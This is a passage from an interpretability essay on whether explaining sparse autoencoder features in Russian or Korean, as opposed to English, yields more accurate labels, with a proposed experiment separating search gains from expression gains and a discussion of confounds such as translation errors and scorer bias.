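A label also can't describe a distinction that the dictionary hasn't learned. If a model distinguishes light from dark blue but the SAE has a single feature for both, the difference may be left in the reconstruction error, and *goluboy* would be the wrong label for that feature. Fixing this requires a different dictionary, perhaps one trained on text in many languages.

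### Dictionaries trained on multilingual text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests how much it matters that most SAEs are trained only on English text. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained pairs of SAEs with identical settings, one on English Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Korean, Russian and Tibetan.

They then used the features to control which language a model writes in. For each language, they took the average feature activity on its text, subtracted the average on text in the other languages, and used the difference to push the model towards that language while it translated or summarized. With Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better than the English-only ones on every reported measure, including translation quality. The gains were smaller with Llama.

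The study also has an example of a dictionary losing information that the model has. The researchers measured how distinct the languages are in each layer from the correlations between these difference vectors. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for $N$ languages, the separability is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_{k} \lambda_k}$$

Separability is zero when all the vectors lie along a single direction. In Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, separability was lower than in the model's own activations at every layer. The researchers suspect that this results from a combination of English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs.

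None of this involved labels or word boundaries. A dictionary that better distinguishes Korean text from Russian text may still have a single feature for all shades of blue. The training was also short. The researchers selected 2.1 billion tokens for each SAE, but the 30,000 training steps they describe cover only about 123 million, or roughly 6 million per language. Both kinds of SAE were trained for the same length, so the comparison is fair, but either kind might lack a feature for a distinction that matters only in occasional sentences.

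Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* covers more languages. It describes SAEs trained on text balanced across 61 languages for Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70. In the main version of the model, about 76% of the 16,384 features were active broadly across scripts, 6% mainly in one script and only 1.4% mainly in one language. Like the evenness score of Harrasse and colleagues, these figures measure where a feature is active, not whether it responds to the same thing in each language. The paper also has no English-only SAE for comparison, so the high share of broad features may come from the model rather than the SAE's training text.

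The count of language-specific features was sensitive to how the languages were weighted. An initial rule found 941, of which 752 were Irish. Irish text activates about 645 features per token, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, so it dominated the totals. After a correction that gave every language equal weight, 226 features remained, 93 of them Irish. *ChronoLens* (2026) uses a control that would help here. It trains one dictionary on five languages jointly and a second on the same data with the languages shuffled. It concludes that the real dictionary separates the languages only if that dictionary has at least twice as many language-specific features as the shuffled one.

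Multilingual training therefore seems a sensible precaution and may be necessary for some categories. But neither project looked for a feature that matches a Russian or Korean word better than an English one.

### Search and expression

Suppose the dictionary does contain a light blue feature, and the test is the earlier one with 50 active texts, 25 dark blue texts and 25 about neither. The English label is "blue" and scores 75%. An explainer writing in Russian produces *goluboy*, which scores 100%.

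The Russian description scores 100%, but so does its English translation if the translator turns *goluboy* into "light blue". The explainer could have given the right answer in English but hadn't found it. The whole improvement is therefore a gain from search, meaning that another language prompted a better description that can also be stated in English. A gain from expression is an improvement that disappears when someone translates the better description into English of similar length.

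The two add up to the total. With $S_{en}$ and $S_{ru}$ as the scores of the English and Russian labels, and $S_{ru \to en}$ as the score of the Russian label's English translation:

$$S_{ru} - S_{en} = \underbrace{(S_{ru \to en} - S_{en})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(S_{ru} - S_{ru \to en})}_{\text{expression}}$$

For the light blue feature, search accounts for 25 points and expression for none. Now suppose the feature covers everything *goluboy* does, and five of the 50 active texts are about pigeons or greyish cats. "Light blue" misses those five and scores 95%, "blue" misses them as well and scores 70%, and *goluboy* still scores 100%. Of the 30-point gap between "blue" and *goluboy*, search accounts for 25 points and expression for five.

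A longer English label could recover the five points by mentioning pigeons and cats. A gain from expression therefore depends on how long a label may be, and would probably be close to zero if there were no limit. It is useful to someone who reads thousands of labels and wants them short. Anyone who wants accurate labels benefits from a gain from search, even if the final labels are in English.

### An experiment

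To find out where any improvement comes from, researchers would need to vary the language of the examples and the language of the label separately. The examples could be in English, Russian, Korean or a mixture of all three, and the label in any one of the three languages, which would give each feature twelve labels. Translating each label into the other two languages would bring the total to 36 versions, all scored on the same texts.

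The features should come from domains where the languages are known to differ. They should also include one in which English makes the finer distinction and one in which all three languages agree:

| Active on | Hard negatives | Language expected to help |
|---|---|---|
| Light blue things | Dark blue things | Russian |
| Things that fit tightly, such as a ring on a finger | Apples put in a bowl, cups put on a table | Korean |
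| Hands | Arms | English |
| Dogs | Wolves | None |

Hands are included because the Russian word *ruka* also covers the arm. If explainers rely on the vocabulary of the language they write in, Russian labels should be better than English ones for light blue and worse for hands. An explainer that was simply better in one language would write better labels in that language for both.

Researchers would have to choose the features by measuring their activity on texts about light and dark blue, and likewise in the other domains, without looking at existing labels. They might find very few suitable features, which would leave little room for error in English labels in these domains. The search should start in the first half of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by at least nine of 15 languages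 were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

All the labels should be tested on the same texts, half of which activate the feature and half of which do not, with equal numbers from each language. Otherwise a feature that responds weakly to Korean text could make a good label look bad. The texts should be translations of one another. One version of the experiment should remove colour words, as in the comparison of pink and light blue, and another should keep them.

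For the light blue feature, the percentages might come out in several ways:

| English examples: English label, Russian label | Russian examples: English label, Russian label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 100 | 75, 100 | The label's language matters |
| 75, 75 | 100, 100 | The examples' language matters |
| 100, 75 | 75, 100 | Labels get worse when the two languages differ |
| 75, 75 | 75, 75 | The explainer is vague in both, or needs contrasting examples |
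| 100, 100 | 100, 100 | English labels were adequate |

If the label's language matters, the translations show whether the gain comes from search or expression. If only the examples' language matters, English labels written from Russian excerpts would work as well as Russian ones. We should expect the third pattern if the effect Banerjee and colleagues found came from mismatched languages and not from English.

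In practice, Russian labels might correct the boundary for only 30% of the light blue features and change nothing for the rest. The average gain would then be 7.5 points. With 40 features and 100 test texts per label, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the experiment could detect that gain. With ten features, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the gain would be hard to distinguish from chance.

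### What else could change the scores

Many language models write better in English than in other languages. In *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025), automatic judges rated the English output of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models above their output in other languages, while models built for European languages scored more evenly. A Korean label might therefore score badly because the explainer writes poor Korean. This would hide a real benefit of explaining in several languages, so a null result from an explainer that is weak in those languages is little evidence against one.

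The dog features measure this handicap, because all three languages have a word for "dog" and any difference in score must have another cause. Researchers could subtract it from the difference for light blue:

$$G = (S_{ru} - S_{en})_{\text{light blue}} - (S_{ru} - S_{en})_{\text{dog}}$$

If Russian labels score 10 points higher for light blue features but 5 points lower for dog features, the corrected gain is 15 points. This assumes that Russian labels have the same handicap for both kinds of feature, which is more believable with many control features than with one.

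Translation can badly distort the results. A translator putting "blue" into Russian may choose *siniy*, the word for dark blue. That label is wrong about all 50 active texts and all 25 dark blue ones, so the score falls from 75% to 25%. Carelessly translating *goluboy* as "blue" skews the analysis in the opposite direction, making a gain from search look like a gain from expression.

As a safeguard, two bilingual speakers should translate each label independently and keep their versions close to the original in length. They should not see the excerpts or the scores, since a translator who knew that the feature did not activate on navy might change "blue" to "light blue" to make the label more accurate. The same problem arises in testing automatic judges. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) instructed the translating model to preserve every mistake in the original answers. An automatic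 check for missing text and changed numbers then flagged 19 of 419 items as risky, but such a check would not detect a missing "light".

Another difficulty is that the scorer may understand English labels best. In Yin's main results, four language models judged which of two answers followed an instruction better, with the same material in English, Chinese and a mixture. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed with the language.

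When the judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called it a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so this was not a simple preference for English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges mostly lean towards the English answer when the question is in English, so the preference evidently depends on the setting. In detection scoring the scorer never compares two labels, so how well it understands each language is the larger concern. A loss of 3 to 6 points from reading Russian could hide most of an average gain of 7.5. The loss may be worse in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study in which a judge had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

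Labels written by people can help check whether the scorer works equally well in each language. If speakers' own best descriptions of a feature score 97% in English and 91% in Russian, the scorer probably accounts for about six points of any difference between the two. It would also help to have people score some of the texts. For the model scores, two models could each write labels and test the other's, as Qwen and Mistral models did in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

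The gain from search largely avoids this difficulty, because $S_{ru \to en}$ and $S_{en}$ are both scores of English labels. Only the gain from expression requires a scorer that reads Russian as well as English. The experiment would therefore give more reliable evidence about the gain from search, which also has more practical value.

Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. If the dark blue texts were longer than the others, a scorer could learn to reject long texts. Chen recommends comparing each score with that of the best rule that ignores the label, and with that of a label from a different feature. On test texts without the positional clue, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when given the right labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. A multilingual test would need the same comparison in every language.

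The easiest way to get a misleading result is to give the multilingual method more attempts. If an explainer has a 30% chance of writing "light blue" each time, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^n$$

If each label has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. A method that collects labels in five languages and keeps the best would therefore easily beat a single English label, even if no language were better than another. The fair comparison is five English labels against one label in each of five languages. Researchers should also choose the best label on one set of texts and report its score on another, or luck will inflate both results.

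The five English attempts should use different draws of examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much of the variation in detection scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The values for two models were 0.18 and 0.07 when only the random draw of examples changed, and 0.75 and 0.85 when only the explainer changed. Much of an apparent effect of Russian could therefore come from which examples were drawn, so each language should also receive translations of the same draws.

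### Cheaper remedies

Karne suggests keeping the labels in English but taking the examples from several languages, and also flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations, but didn't test either idea. The first might work well for the light blue feature, because an explainer that finds *goluboy* in its Russian excerpts has to translate the word into English, and "light blue" is the natural choice.

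Multilingual examples don't guarantee good labels, however. A feature active on nearly all Thai text was labelled as being about "Thailand", even though the examples were drawn from a pool of 15 languages. Cohere Labs had a language model label features from their strongest examples in 61 languages, and for a meaningful fraction of the features, the strongest example didn't fit the label. One feature labelled as Japanese politeness was most active on a Tamil word.

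Longer labels take even less work. They have room to mention pigeons and cats, but an explainer that hasn't noticed the absence of navy uniforms will have nothing useful to add. Training the explainer may help more. *SAEExplainer* trains one with feedback from the feature's activity and tests the resulting labels on people. Annotators read a label and chose which of two similar texts activates the feature, without knowing which method had written the label. The trained explainer's labels helped them more than the alternatives did, so better search can improve labels even when it is done entirely in English.

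Showing the explainer hard negatives addresses the problem most directly, since a few texts about navy uniforms that don't activate the feature show that "blue" is wrong. In image models, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) found that contrasting examples produced labels that were more descriptive and better at telling similar things apart. If this carries over to text, a better prompt might provide most of the benefit of a Russian label.

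Another option is to do without labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes a test called intruder detection, in which a person or a language model sees five short texts and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate a feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. The researchers tried the test on 56 features from a small model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs.

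They also question whether a feature needs a meaning that fits in a few words. They consider a feature interpretable if people can intuitively tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, regardless of how those people would describe the difference. This definition suits a feature like the one for tight fit, which an English speaker might recognize from examples involving a cassette and a ring long before finding a phrase for it.

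The intruders in the study were ordinary inactive texts, so the odd one out among four texts about clear skies could be a recipe. Replacing the recipe with a text about a navy-blue uniform would test whether readers notice the boundary between light and dark blue. If English speakers regularly picked out the uniform, they could see the boundary, and the English label "blue" had failed to state it. If Russian speakers did much better than English speakers, that would be some evidence that a Russian label could add information that the English label lacks.

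A faster alternative in the same work is example embedding scoring. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score depends on whether new active texts are closer to known active texts than to inactive ones. These scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human results. They also depend mostly on the surrounding context, not on the words that activate the feature, so the method is poor at distinguishing similar features. Measures of this kind may not be interchangeable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found no correlation between the standard measures of interpretability in SAEs for image models.

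Intruder detection can reveal that a label is missing something, but it does not produce labels. Making several attempts at a label in English, with hard negatives, seems to give the best results for the effort, and explaining in other languages should be used only if it does better.

### Disagreement as a warning

A weakness of hard negatives is that someone has to suspect that dark blue matters before they can look for texts about it. Other languages might make up for this. The proposed experiment relies on differences that linguists have already described, but nobody knows in advance which differences matter for an arbitrary feature out of 131,000.

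A Russian label can give researchers a reason to doubt an English one. Suppose one explainer labels a feature "blue" and another labels it *goluboy*, which means light blue. The first label predicts that the feature will be active on text about a navy-blue uniform, and the second predicts that it won't. Researchers can check this directly, without deciding which language is better or trusting a judge. This is the best argument for explaining in several languages, and it holds even if no reader ever uses a Russian label.

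Evidence from a related task supports using disagreement this way instead of taking a vote. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), majority votes across languages were unstable and did much worse than the ordinary judge on two benchmarks. A method that used the disagreements to revise the judgments did better. Voting among repeated attempts in one language made little difference, apparently because the attempts were too similar. If labels behave like judgments, five English labels might all be "blue", and the fair comparison, between five English labels and labels in five languages, would favour the languages after all.

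Most disagreements will still be false alarms. Suppose 2% of labels have a boundary error of this kind, and the Russian and English labels disagree for 80% of those features but also for 20% of the others. The share of disagreements that reveal a real error is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.2} \approx 7.5\%$$

In a dictionary of 131,000 features, that means checking about 27,800 disagreements to find about 2,100 errors. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the errors are rare. Automatic checking might make the work practical, and using Russian labels only for colour features or Korean labels only for spatial ones would reduce the number of disagreements to check. Researchers should also measure how often two English labels for the same feature disagree, since only disagreement above that rate is due to language.

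The opposing case is that a stronger English explainer with varied examples might raise the same suspicions with less work. It would need no translation, and researchers could check its labels without knowing Russian or Korean. If the features follow English word boundaries, *goluboy* would always be a false alarm. The comparison of five English attempts with five languages would show which case is stronger, but the available evidence doesn't settle it.

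Agreement between languages is weaker evidence than disagreement. French and German explainers would probably choose "blue" just as an English one would, because their languages also have one everyday word for the color, and all three explainers may be the same model reading the same excerpts. People can also trust agreement too much. *DECODE* (2026) studied people checking automatic labels. One participant, who couldn't make sense of a feature, adopted a description that several explainers agreed on, "careful examination of records", but then went back to the examples and found several that didn't fit.

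Explainers would miss some boundaries whatever language they used. The same participant compared two features, one active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". Each feature's label had looked accurate, and the participant noticed the gap only when reading the two sets of examples side by side.
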